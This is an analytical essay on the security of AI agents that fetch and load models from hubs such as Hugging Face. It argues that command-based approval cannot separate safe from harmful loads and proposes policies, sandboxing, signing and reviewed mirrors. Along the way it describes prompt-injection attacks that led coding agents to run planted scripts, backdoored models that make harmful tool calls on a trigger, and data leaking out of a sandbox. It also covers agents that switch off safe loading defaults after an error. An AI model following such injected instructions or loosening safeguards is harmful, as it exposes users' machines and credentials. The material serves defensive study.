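- A chat template that tried to escape from its engine

PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks the pickles in its default mode, and the restricted engine in transformers blocks the template, so only the Python is left unblocked. In one test, run 14 seconds after the upload, the agent leaked its own credentials.

About five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second model. In between, it had uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader responded. The second model had no weights or pickle file, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The model searched for the folders and database settings of what seems to have been one particular service for running models. JFrog found that the repositories meant for stolen data were empty, which supports its conclusion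 that there were no outside victims.

Scanning the weights could not have caught the fake Privacy Filter, the second ARTEX model, or the malicious chat templates that Düzgün found that month, because the code was not in the weights in any of these cases.

### The case for scanning anyway

Most of the malicious models that researchers have collected are easy to detect. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, picklescan and ModelScan each flagged 84 of 85 models from the MalHug collection, most of which call well-known dangerous functions. This result somewhat overstates how well the scanners work, because their developers have had time to learn from these models and because researchers are more likely to find obvious ones. But even a scanner with gaps, such as those ModelScan showed in the PickleBall tests, stops attackers who merely copy an old payload.

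Static scanning also lets a hub examine uploads far faster than people could, because the scanner reads a few instructions and doesn't need to load the model. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Protect AI's partnership with Hugging Face scanned 4 million models in its first six months.

A hub's scan covers users even if they don't change how they work. Weights-only loading helps only where the library leaves it on, and NeMo's developers turned it off so their models would keep loading. Liu and colleagues recommend safer formats and allowlists but acknowledge that each user has to set up an allowlist tool on their own machine. They conclude that their attacks make thorough scanning by hubs more necessary, because some library maintainers can't or won't close the routes attackers use.

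A takedown after a scan or an outside report, such as the same-day takedown in the ARTEX case, protects every later user, including those who never look at a badge. Hugging Face can also improve its scanners after an attack, as it did with the broken pickles. It then has to rescan files that already passed, because a badge reflects only what the scanner could recognise when it examined the file.

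## Why agents that fetch models run code nobody reviewed

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries them out. Many harnesses first check an action by asking a person to approve the command or by comparing it with a list of permitted commands. These checks work badly for a command that loads a model, because the command is short and looks routine but may run code that a stranger wrote.

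Second-order code is code that runs because of a command but doesn't appear in it. Almost every command runs some. For example, `python report.py` runs the Python interpreter, the script, and every library the script imports. People rarely worry about this because they chose to install those programs and the code stays the same between runs. Loading a model, however, can download and run second-order code that the user never chose.

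### One task, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to sort 5,000 letters into complaints, orders and questions. This example uses an invented repository but describes the library's real behaviour.

1. The agent looks for a text classifier and picks the repository `example-lab/letter-sorter`.
2. It writes a script, `classify.py`, that calls `from_pretrained("example-lab/letter-sorter")`.
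3. The harness asks the worker for permission to run `python classify.py`. The worker agrees and allows the command for the rest of the session.
4. The load fails because the repository defines its own architecture. The error message recommends passing `trust_remote_code=True`.
5. The agent adds the argument and runs `python classify.py` again. The harness doesn't ask, because the worker has already allowed this command.
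6. The library downloads the repository's Python files and imports them. The model sorts the letters, and the agent reports the totals.

| Code that ran | Who wrote it | Who could have read it first |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent | The worker, who saw it |
| `classify.py` | The agent | The worker, by opening the file before each run |
| transformers and PyTorch | Their maintainers | Anyone, since the releases are public |
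| The repository's Python files | The uploader | Anyone who visited the repository, though nobody in this task did |
| Anything those files download when they start | Whoever controls the server | Possibly only its author |

Both runs used the same command. The only difference was one argument in a file the worker had no reason to reopen, and that argument let a stranger's code run on the worker's computer. The same can happen when a pickle checkpoint is loaded with `weights_only=False`, except that the stranger's instructions are in the weights file.

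### The argument

The general argument has five premises:

1. The command names a repository, not its contents.
2. The contents decide what runs.
3. Reviewing the command, or the code the agent wrote, therefore doesn't fix the effects.
4. What runs has the agent's credentials, files and network access.
5. A consent prompt protects little when the agent answers it.

If the premises hold, a rule based on visible commands can block every model load, but it can't reliably block only the harmful ones or limit what an allowed load can do.

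### A name is not a set of files

Without a pinned commit, the same repository name can point to different files at different times, because the owner can publish new ones. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An old command may then fetch the new owner's files.

The same string can also refer to a local folder or a repository on the hub, because `from_pretrained` accepts both. If the code's author meant a local folder but it is missing from the machine running the code, the call may fetch a stranger's repository instead. Checkmarx, another security company, calls this model confusion and reports finding popular code samples from leading technology companies that could run malicious code if used unchanged.

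An agent may also invent the name of a model repository. The only direct evidence of this seems to be from 2023. *Gorilla*, a study of how well language models write calls to software libraries, reported that GPT-4 sometimes filled in a Hugging Face loading call with a GitHub name that matched no Hugging Face repository, and sometimes with a placeholder such as `your_model_name`.

The evidence for code repositories is newer and much better. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the name of a GitHub project and asked for the command to copy it. A GitHub address also includes the project's owner, which the models had to supply. They got the owner wrong in 92.4 percent of 6,000 answers about ten popular projects from 2025, but in only 0.9 percent of answers about five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. In 27 percent of the answers about the recent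 projects, the models gave an owner name that didn't exist, so an attacker could have registered it.

Agents rarely make this error when they search the web first. In one set of tests on Cursor CLI, a coding agent that works in a terminal, 93.4 percent of the addresses were correct when the agent searched and 0.9 percent when it didn't. It skipped the search in 442 of 1,381 runs. In another set of tests, on recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73 percent of runs and made no mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31 percent and had an average error rate of 71.5 percent.

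Newer models have replaced these and may well search more often. Their training data still doesn't include projects that appeared after they were trained, and many of the models an agent might download are recent.

Earlier research found that commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the software package names they gave, and open models 21.7 percent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the test on five newer models and found much lower but nonzero rates. Models can do much worse when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), one request for help with a nonexistent package misled 16 of 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2's answer included an install command and a security tip.

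Pinning a download to a commit hash fixes which files an agent gets, which is the best objection to the claim that agents run unreviewed code. But the hash doesn't show what the files do. An agent that copies the latest hash from the repository's page has only pinned whatever the uploader last published.

### Safe defaults and the errors they cause

When a loader follows unrestricted pickle instructions or imports a repository's Python files, the repository's contents determine what code runs. But loaders now block both by default, and fewer than 2 percent of Hugging Face repositories contain custom Python code. An agent that never changed these defaults would avoid most of the danger, and most loads by agents are probably harmless already.

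However, those averages mostly describe models that people publish in good faith. An attacker can publish a repository that won't load under the defaults, so any agent that picks it gets an error message with instructions for loosening them. The first fake Llama model in the ARTEX uploads of November 2026 worked this way on up-to-date software, which blocked its other two routes.

People follow these instructions too. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, a proposed change to a GitHub project, ahmetozer27 quotes PyTorch's error message and sets `weights_only=False`. This may have been sensible if the project made the checkpoint itself. An agent that looks up the error will also find official support for the looser setting. When announcing the new default, mikaylagawarecki told users to set `weights_only=False` for files that contain whole saved models.

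Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often coding models write `trust_remote_code=True` or `weights_only=False`, either on the first attempt or after an error. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving agents tasks in which the default load fails and counting how many loosen the setting, choose another model, or stop and ask.

Indirect evidence suggests the rate isn't negligible. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the two trust flags and found more than 13,000 issues and 4,000 pull requests before filtering. Coding models learn from public material like this, which often presents the flag as the fix for a failed load. But a newer model may also have learned to warn the user, and only a test would show which tendency is stronger.

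A load can also be unrestricted when nothing in the agent's code shows it. For example, an agent that calls flair's `SequenceTagger.load` has changed no default and sees no error.

### Two runs that look the same to a reviewer

The same command could load a harmless version of a repository today and a harmful one tomorrow. If a harness's rule takes only the command as its input, it has to treat both runs alike.

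Making the rule random doesn't help, because if it permits the command with probability *p*, it is right about the harmless run with probability *p* and right about the harmful run with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so the rule can't be certain of getting both right. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Agent Approval Laundering* for any decision based on a record that is the same for two runs with different effects. Their example is `npm run build`, a common command for building a web project. The project's files determine which script it starts, and one version of the script works locally while another downloads something.

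The proof applies only if the rule's whole input is the same in both runs. A rule that also takes the repository's files as input can distinguish the two versions. The result therefore shows that rules based only on commands are limited and that a better rule needs input that differs between the versions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much approval records leave out. They compared 111 records with what happened after each command ran, sorting effects into six broad types, such as changing files or using the network. Forty records omitted at least one type of effect that occurred. General knowledge of the command, such as that installing a package writes files, reduced this number to 17. Reading the project's configuration before the run reduced it to 13.

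Of the 111 cases, 100 were artificial test projects, so the share of 40 in 111 isn't an estimate for everyday use. In the 11 runs on real projects, the number of incomplete records fell from 10 to 2 with knowledge of the command, and to none with the configuration. That is encouraging for ordinary development tools. But none of the cases involved loading a model, and someone who knows that a command loads a model still knows little about what a repository's Python will do.

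Better information also led to unnecessary approval requests. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to the record and applied a policy to it, the policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. Of the 17 that went on to run, 9 produced no type of effect beyond those in the original record. People who get that many unnecessary requests are likely to stop reading them.

Reviewing the agent's script as well as the command catches more. A harness that searched `classify.py` for `trust_remote_code=True` would have stopped the second run in the letter-sorting task. But it would also stop every legitimate use of the flag and miss cases like flair.

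### Reading the repository first

A strong objection is that an agent could read the repository before loading it. A model's architecture code usually fits in a few files, which a current coding agent can read in seconds. The agent should notice code that collects passwords, and it may well be more careful than a person in a hurry. Reading the files also gives the reviewer the information that was missing from the command.

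However, the agent has to read the code and load the same commit it read. The agents that Spira and colleagues tested on Cursor CLI skipped a web search, an even easier check, in about a third of runs. Scan results can't replace reading the code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including ClamAV and picklescan, on repositories with custom code and found nothing in the Python that runs at load time, but this doesn't show the code was safe, because these tools mainly examine weights files.

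Pickle checkpoints are harder to judge than Python files. When Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports in a popular flair model as suspicious, Kellas and colleagues had to go through the pickle's operations by hand and then read flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless. They consider this too much work for every user to repeat for every model. An agent could do it with less effort, but it would still need to know what the library's models normally contain.

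Even reading the files can expose an agent to attack, because they may contain text written to influence it. Spira and colleagues registered the address that models most often invented for one popular project, then put a harmless test script there with a README containing instructions to run it. In 20 trials, the coding assistant Windsurf fetched the false repository every time and ran the script 13 times. GitHub's Copilot Chat fetched it 7 times and ran the script each time.

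Some of the code an agent runs isn't in the repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems. The target was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was asked to get a newly downloaded project running.

The project's notes described an ordinary setup. Claude Code installed the required packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error because nobody had initialised it. The error message included the command to fix this, and Claude Code ran it. That command started a setup script, which fetched text from a source the attacker controlled and ran it as a command. The attacker then had remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions, while the developer's screen showed only two lines about a successful setup.

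Hall and Engelbrecht write that the damaging command was "three indirection steps away" from anything Claude Code had evaluated. The attacker could change it at any time without editing the repository. Pinning the commit wouldn't have helped, because the commit contained only the instruction to fetch something.

The article's claim that every file would pass review seems too strong. A script that downloads text and runs it is a well-known warning sign, and an agent that opened the script before running it would have had a reason to stop. The article describes one successful attack and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

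In both the demonstration and the letter-sorting task, the agent hit a routine error, applied the fix given in the error message, and so ran code it had never read. The project in the demonstration wasn't a model repository, though.

### What the code can reach

Agents often have a lot of access, and code that runs when they load a model has the same access. Hall and Engelbrecht list the keys that a developer's environment may contain, including those for Anthropic's models, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. The agent behind the ARTEX uploads leaked its own keys this way, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face spread from the first machine to others.

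The best practical answer is probably to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. If the code can't reach anything valuable, it hardly matters who wrote it. This supports the argument's conclusion, because a sandbox limits the effects whatever the command looks like, so someone who relies on one has stopped relying on rules about commands.

The question still matters because the task requires some access. The letters have to be in the sandbox, and the agent needs some way to get the model. Even a small opening can be enough to leak a secret. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) altered a model so that it sent a secret out of a sandbox that blocked all network traffic except name lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses. The results also have to leave the sandbox, and if they include a program, someone will probably run it somewhere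 with more permissions.

### Who answers the prompt

Designers of consent prompts assume that the person answering bears the risk and can find out more before deciding. Neither is true when an agent answers. The agent has been told to finish the task, and it may know nothing about the repository beyond the text of the message. It can consent by typing "y" in a terminal or, in an unattended script, by editing its own code after the load fails, and the user may never learn that consent was requested.

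People often don't review the code either. In *When I load model*, a support forum post, a user reports that the library still asked for permission to run custom code after they had set the trust flag. The library downloaded one of the Python files only after the user typed "y". The prompt included a link to the repository, but the user doesn't mention reading the code there. Zhang and colleagues point out that a command has the same effects whether a person or an agent enters it.

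These are problems with consent prompts in general, and the argument doesn't depend on people being careful. Replacing a careless person with a careless agent still makes matters worse. Someone who types "y" at least knows that a stranger's code has run and can connect it with any strange behaviour later, while the office worker in the example doesn't know the code ran. An agent can also load many models in the time a person takes to try one.

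Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Spira and colleagues looked at 60 combinations of a model and a recent project. In 12 of them, a single wrong address made up at least 90 percent of the answers, and some wrong addresses came from all six models. An attacker who registers one such address can catch many users. People's mistakes are probably more varied, which makes each one less useful to an attacker.

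Asking the person rather than the agent to approve code helps only if the approval covers the code that will run. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens when a developer opens a downloaded project in a coding agent and marks the folder as trusted. OpenAI's Codex asks for separate approval of hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. It records a hash of each hook's definition and asks again if the definition changes. But the approval doesn't cover the contents of scripts the definition refers to, so a script can change while the hook remains approved.

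Datadog Security Labs also found ways for a trusted project to run code without a hook, in both Codex and Claude Code, before the developer typed a request. The developer had agreed to trust the folder, but few people would read everything in it. The lab advises treating the decision to trust a project as a decision to run its setup script.

### When the download becomes part of the agent

Some agents download add-ons. OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to the user's terminal, can install skills from a public hub. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a type of task. Spira and colleagues found that models asked to install a skill sometimes named one that didn't exist. For some combinations of skill and model, this happened in up to 100 percent of attempts. They tested the full attack on OpenClaw and two similar assistants, with ten trials per setup. The attack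 ran code in all ten trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in four with GPT-5.4 Codex on OpenClaw. Because agents follow the instructions in a skill, a hostile skill can work without exploiting a flaw in a file loader.

A downloaded model can have even more influence. The classifier in the letter-sorting task only produces labels, so once it has loaded safely, the worst it can do is sort the letters badly. But if the agent connects a downloaded language model to tools, or a user replaces the agent's own model with one from a hub, the new model chooses the actions. It outputs each action as a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs, which the harness executes.

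In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as search output, and then to make a harmful tool call. In some versions, the model also carried on with its normal work. Across three coding harnesses, the attack succeeded in up to 96.2 percent of cases. Some of the altered models also scored higher than the originals on standard coding tests, which would give people a reason to download them.

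None of the protections for loading would stop this, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded model is free of it. The malicious chat templates of November 2026 were a simpler attempt at a similar result.

Rules about commands are more useful here than during a load, because the harness receives each tool call before executing it. If the model tries to delete the user's files, a rule can block the command. But a tampered model could write a command that looks routine, such as one that installs a package or loads another model. The harmful part would then be second-order code again, and a rule could check only the name of the package or model.

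## Specifying and confining what a model load may do

A harness can't distinguish a harmless model load from a harmful one by the command alone, but its operator can decide in advance what a load should do. An ordinary load reads files and builds a model in memory. If the process tries to do anything else, such as open a network connection, the operator has a reason to stop it, regardless of who wrote the code or what the command looked like.

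### The effects of an ordinary load

Four kinds of effect cover most of what matters: the files a load reads (*R*), the files it writes (*W*), the machines it contacts (*N*) and the code it imports (*M*). A specification gives a permitted set for each. A load complies if

*R ⊆ R₀, W ⊆ W₀, N ⊆ N₀* and *M ⊆ M₀*,

where the sets marked with a zero are the permitted ones. Starting another program counts as importing that program's code.

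Downloading and loading need separate specifications, although `from_pretrained` normally does both in one call. (Its `local_files_only` setting restricts it to files already on the disk.)

| Effect | While downloading | While loading |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The download tool's own files | The Python installation and the model's folder |
| Writes | One new folder for the model | Temporary files |
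| Contacts | The hub | Nothing |
| Imports | Installed software | Installed software |

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, derived specifications like the right-hand column by observing models as they ran. They ran 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded the requests each made to the operating system, and checked every new kind of action by hand. Their specification for a PyTorch load permits almost exactly the reads and writes in the table, plus printed messages and a few harmless requests, such as for the current time. Keras is slightly more complicated because loading a model can legitimately run `uname`, a small program that prints the system's name.

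They then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. Their tool, RE-MOAT, flagged 23, all of them malicious. Harmless loads therefore seem uniform enough for one short specification to cover nearly all of them. The researchers inspected only the flagged files, so the number of malicious files the tool missed is unknown. They also excluded 10,815 files, mainly because those needed extra packages, and such files may well behave less predictably.

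A specification that covers only the effects of a load can pass a file that runs untrusted code, provided the code does no harm while it is monitored. On the model collection from the PickleBall study, RE-MOAT passed 21 files that the original study had labelled malicious. Eighteen of these used `eval` only to print a message. Digregorio and colleagues count them as harmless because they don't compromise the host. But whoever wrote the files could still run code, and might have written code that waits until nobody is monitoring it. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim to catch attackers who try to evade the monitoring. A cautious operator will therefore also restrict where the code comes from.

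### A policy for one agent

Suppose an operator wants an agent to load models through the transformers library without asking anyone. The policy has four preconditions:

1. The `revision` argument is a full commit hash.
2. The caller sets `use_safetensors=True`, and the repository has safetensors weights at that commit.
3. The `model_type` entry in that commit's `config.json` names an architecture in the installed library.
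4. The caller sets `trust_remote_code=False`.

The postcondition is that no code imported during the load came from the repository.

Without the second precondition, the loader could fall back to a pickle. The fourth requires an explicit `False` so that the agent never gets a consent prompt to answer.

The preconditions cover what the caller asked for, but the library may do something else. A load that exploited CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a configuration file choose a kernel repository, could have met all four preconditions and still imported an attacker's Python code. Checking the postcondition as well would have revealed the import.

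A simple check is to list the Python modules in memory before and after the load and look up which file each new one came from. This finds mistakes in the library, but it isn't reliable against hostile code, which can edit the list while it runs. The operator therefore also needs a check outside the process.

### Four commands under the policy

The first two commands use the real Qwen repository from earlier, and the last two use invented ones.

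```python
# A
AutoModel.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B")

# B
AutoModel.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=True, trust_remote_code=False)

# C
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/letter-sorter",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=True, trust_remote_code=True)

# D
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/old-classifier",
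    revision="<full commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=False, weights_only=True,
    trust_remote_code=False)
```

| Command | Exact commit | Tensor-only weights | Built-in architecture | Remote code refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Not required | Yes | Not explicitly | Refused |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

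Command A would probably load the same files as B today. It fails because `revision` defaults to `main`, whose contents can change. The agent can fix this itself by looking up the current hash and adding the missing arguments.

The agent can't fix C. The library has no version of this architecture, so changing the flag to `False` would only make the load fail. Someone has to review the repository's code, or the agent has to pick another model.

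Refusing D is more debatable, because weights-only loading would probably handle the file safely on PyTorch 2.10 or later, and a looser policy could admit it. The stricter policy means the operator doesn't have to rely on the restricted pickle interpreter, which has had serious flaws, but someone has to convert the file before it can be loaded.

A checker can test the first and fourth preconditions from the arguments alone, but it has to read the repository's files at that commit to test the other two.

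### Where to enforce the policy

The agent's tool layer, where the harness approves or blocks each call, is the easiest place to add a rule, but it is the weakest place if the rule matches command text. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address or if the address is in a variable. The documentation also says that a rule blocking a command isn't a security boundary around the program, and it recommends sandboxing instead.

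Model loads are harder still because the command `python classify.py` contains none of the arguments that the policy needs to check. More generally, tool-layer rules "govern tool calls, not the processes they start", according to slides on agent permissions from UT Austin.

The operator can make the tool layer more useful by giving the agent a dedicated `load_model` tool that accepts only a repository name and a commit hash. The harness then supplies the other arguments, and the agent can't loosen them. This works only if the agent can't also load models through an ordinary shell.

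The loading library has access to more information, including the final value of each argument and which files it is about to open, and it can stop a load immediately before an import. But its checks run in the same process as any hostile code. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Keras flaw, CVE-2025-9906, that let a model file switch off the library's safe mode during the load. Safe settings also differ between libraries. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) contrasts Keras's safe mode, which blocks saved Python functions, with skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models that asks the user to review and approve unfamiliar types.

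The operating system handles every request to open a file, contact another machine or start a program, however the agent worded its command, so it can enforce the limits on reads, writes and contacts. But it has no information about trust flags, and the loader makes much the same requests to import a Python file as to read one. An operator can make the repository's Python files unreadable, but a pickle can run code without a Python file.

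Digregorio and colleagues compare several ways to monitor these requests on Linux:

- **ptrace** lets another program inspect each request in detail, but can slow the process down.
- **eBPF** runs small checks inside the operating system's core, with less delay.
- **seccomp** can block whole types of request, but struggles to permit one file and refuse another.
- **Kernel security modules** can control access to files and networks, but usually need administrator rights and apply to the whole machine.

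RE-MOAT uses ptrace and only logs violations. Logging is enough for a scanner on a disposable machine, but a user's own computer needs a tool that blocks them.

### What researchers have proved about agent policies

Researchers have recently written policies for agents' tool calls in formal languages, which a program can apply without asking a language model for its opinion. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their program allows a call only if

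- at least one rule permits it
- every applicable requirement holds
- no applicable rule forbids it
- no check ends in an error.

The load policy fits this scheme. One rule permits calls to `load_model`, and the four preconditions are requirements. If `config.json` is missing, the check ends in an error and the program refuses the load.

Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the program allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. An agent therefore can't break the policy, provided that the program receives accurate information, every consequential call goes through it, and the policy expresses what its writers wanted.

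They tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without the program, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. When the program explained its refusals, the rate of completed tasks didn't change significantly. On a second benchmark, the program reduced the success rate of direct attacks on the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the agents in that test had permission only to read, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

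Of the calls the program stopped on the second benchmark, 13 percent used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. The command `python classify.py` is one of these, and the program refuses it because the proof provides no way to approve it safely.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language of simple logical rules. Their system also records which earlier events may have influenced an action, so a policy can block an email that depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document. A rule for model loads could look like this:

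```
Deny(a) :- LoadsModel(a), not ReviewedCommit(a).
```

The rule blocks any action that loads a model unless the records show that someone reviewed the commit. Its guarantee depends on the same assumptions as the one in *LEANGUARD*. On AgentDojo, adding the *LEANGUARD* policy to a prompt-based defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

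*Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a contract with preconditions and postconditions, much like the load policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces the order of calls, so a policy could require an agent to verify a model before loading it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what is recorded about the agent's actions as on the policy language. For example, a rule about commits can't be checked if the record shows only that the agent ran a script.

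Someone also has to write the policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a translation can omit or misstate a condition. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that an enforcement layer without judgement will execute a policy's defects "exactly as written".

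All these guarantees concern the decision to allow a call. Once `load_model` starts a process, something else has to limit what that process does.

### Isolating a load, step by step

In the letter-sorting task, the harness could isolate the model as follows.

1. A download process fetches the chosen commit into an empty folder. It can contact the hub but holds no other credentials, and it never loads the model.
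2. A checker tests the four preconditions against the downloaded files.
3. The harness starts a separate loading process with no network access, no passwords or keys, and limits on memory and time. This process can read the installed libraries, the model's folder and the letters, and can write only to a temporary folder.
4. The process loads the model and sorts the letters.
5. It returns one label per letter as plain text. The harness accepts only "complaint", "order" and "question".
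6. The harness ends the process and deletes the temporary folder.

Anthropic has built some of this into Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system restricts file and network access for the agent's shell commands; by default, these commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and the user has to approve each new network domain.

If a single command both downloads and loads a model, and that command is allowed to reach the hub's domain, the model's code can upload files to the hub. The fake Llama model of November 2026 saved stolen credentials to a Hugging Face repository, so a rule that permitted only Hugging Face wouldn't have stopped it. Steps 1 and 3 prevent this by giving network access only to a process that never runs the model's code.

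The format of the results in step 5 also matters because Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle. If the harness received the labels that way, a hostile model's code could escape its isolation by sending back a malicious pickle. Returning answers as plain text and weights as safetensors avoids this.

The same arrangement can convert a pickle checkpoint to safetensors. Hostile code in the pickle could alter the converted weights, but its author would gain little, since they already chose the original weights. Each model needs a fresh process, though, or code from one could alter the next.

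### Secrets, GPUs, caches and outputs

Some jobs need credentials. A training run may have to read private data and save checkpoints to a company's storage for weeks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a solution for code repositories in which the real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox and the program inside gets a limited credential. A proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that it changes only the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token. A training job could save its checkpoints through a similar proxy that accepts writes to only one folder. Hostile code could then no longer steal the storage key, but it could still save a malicious checkpoint, and the ByteDance intern's attack on training runs shows that this risk is real. The next job should therefore load that file under the same restrictions as a checkpoint from a stranger.

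A process that uses a GPU must communicate with the GPU's driver, a large piece of privileged software that may have flaws. The PyTorch loading specification by Digregorio and colleagues includes no GPU access, because their tool finishes initializing the GPU before monitoring begins. They also measured delays only on CPUs. An operator can load and convert an untrusted checkpoint without a GPU and pass only the tensors to the process that uses one. This doesn't help with a model that needs its own Python code to run. Such a model is probably safest on a machine that no other job shares.

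Files left in a shared cache by a refused load can end up in a later, trusted one. In CVE-2026-80047, transformers saved code before asking for consent. A policy that restricted writes would have caught this flaw, but one that restricted only imports would have missed it. CERT/CC advises users to inspect or clear the cache periodically. A more dependable arrangement is to let only the download process write to the cache and give loading processes a read-only copy.

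Even restricted outputs can carry information. A model that gives each of 5,000 letters one of three labels can encode up to 5,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7,925 bits, or almost 1,000 bytes. That is enough to hold several passwords, which is one reason to keep passwords out of the loading process. Free text is harder to check because no short list covers the acceptable answers. It may include a dangerous command or instructions aimed at the agent, as with the malicious chat templates. The harness can pass the text on, but the agent should be as suspicious of it as of a stranger's web page.

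### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The user's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. A change to any file makes the check fail, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights with an altered configuration.

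Publishers can sign models without keeping a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a service that issues a certificate tied to the publisher's sign-in identity and valid only long enough to sign one model. The service also records each signature in a public log, which makes it hard for an insider to sign a model in secret. This only works if somebody reads the log, and the documentation for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* tells publishers to watch it for signatures they didn't make.

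If the check succeeds, the user knows that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files. The check exposes tampering by a mirror or in a local cache, which a pinned commit alone may not reveal.

A valid signature identifies who signed the files but doesn't show that they are harmless. The account that published the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter could have validly signed it. Users therefore have to know in advance whose signature to expect. An agent that copies the expected identity from the repository's page learns nothing about whether to trust the publisher. A signature also doesn't protect against tampering before signing, such as an insider's changes during training.

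### Model signing in practice

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the signing software on 4 April 2025. Version 1.1 followed around October and added support for hardware security keys. In *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF podcast published in July 2026, project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon. Version 2 is meant to let one file hold several signed statements about a model, such as a test score or the fact that one model is a compressed version of another, whereas each statement currently needs its own file.

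Two hubs have done the most to sign models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but an attacker who takes over an account could presumably get a valid signature too. Maruseac's account of adoption in July 2026 didn't include Hugging Face.

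The loading libraries don't yet check signatures by themselves. Google (2025) planned to build the signing software into machine-learning frameworks, and Maruseac still described this as a future possibility more than a year later. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions have to install a separate tool, download the signature and a certificate, and run the check themselves. Many people will skip this, but a harness could do it automatically before every load.

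### Internal mirrors

An organisation can do the slow checks once and keep the approved models on its own server. Its staff download a model at a fixed commit, convert any pickle in isolation, review any Python and the chat template, and sign the result with the organisation's key. Agents can then download models only from that server. The organisation's signature shows that its own reviewers approved the files, which makes it more useful than the publisher's signature alone.

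A mirror also gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. If the agent invents a repository name, the download fails because the mirror has no such model, even if an attacker has registered the name on a public hub. If the mirror stores approved versions permanently, a publisher's later changes don't reach the agent until someone reviews them.

Kellas and colleagues note that companies already reach model hubs through mirrors. But many mirrors may only store copies to save time and bandwidth, and these will copy malicious models too. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac describes something closer to a reviewed mirror, where some users test a model right after downloading it, move it to storage that nobody can change, and then trust that storage without further checks. An attacker who gets into that storage can reach every agent at once, which makes it a valuable target. Verifying the signature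 again at each load reduces that risk with little extra work.

### Refusals, delay and upkeep

The strict policy would refuse many useful models. Kellas and colleagues found that 21 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories offered their models only as pickle in March 2025. Converting a model once solves this for everyone who uses the mirror, but someone has to do it and check that the converted model gives the same answers. Repositories that need their own Python code are rarer, but they include some new designs, which researchers often want to try on the day they come out. A week-long review could hinder a research group more than a bank that changes its models once a year.

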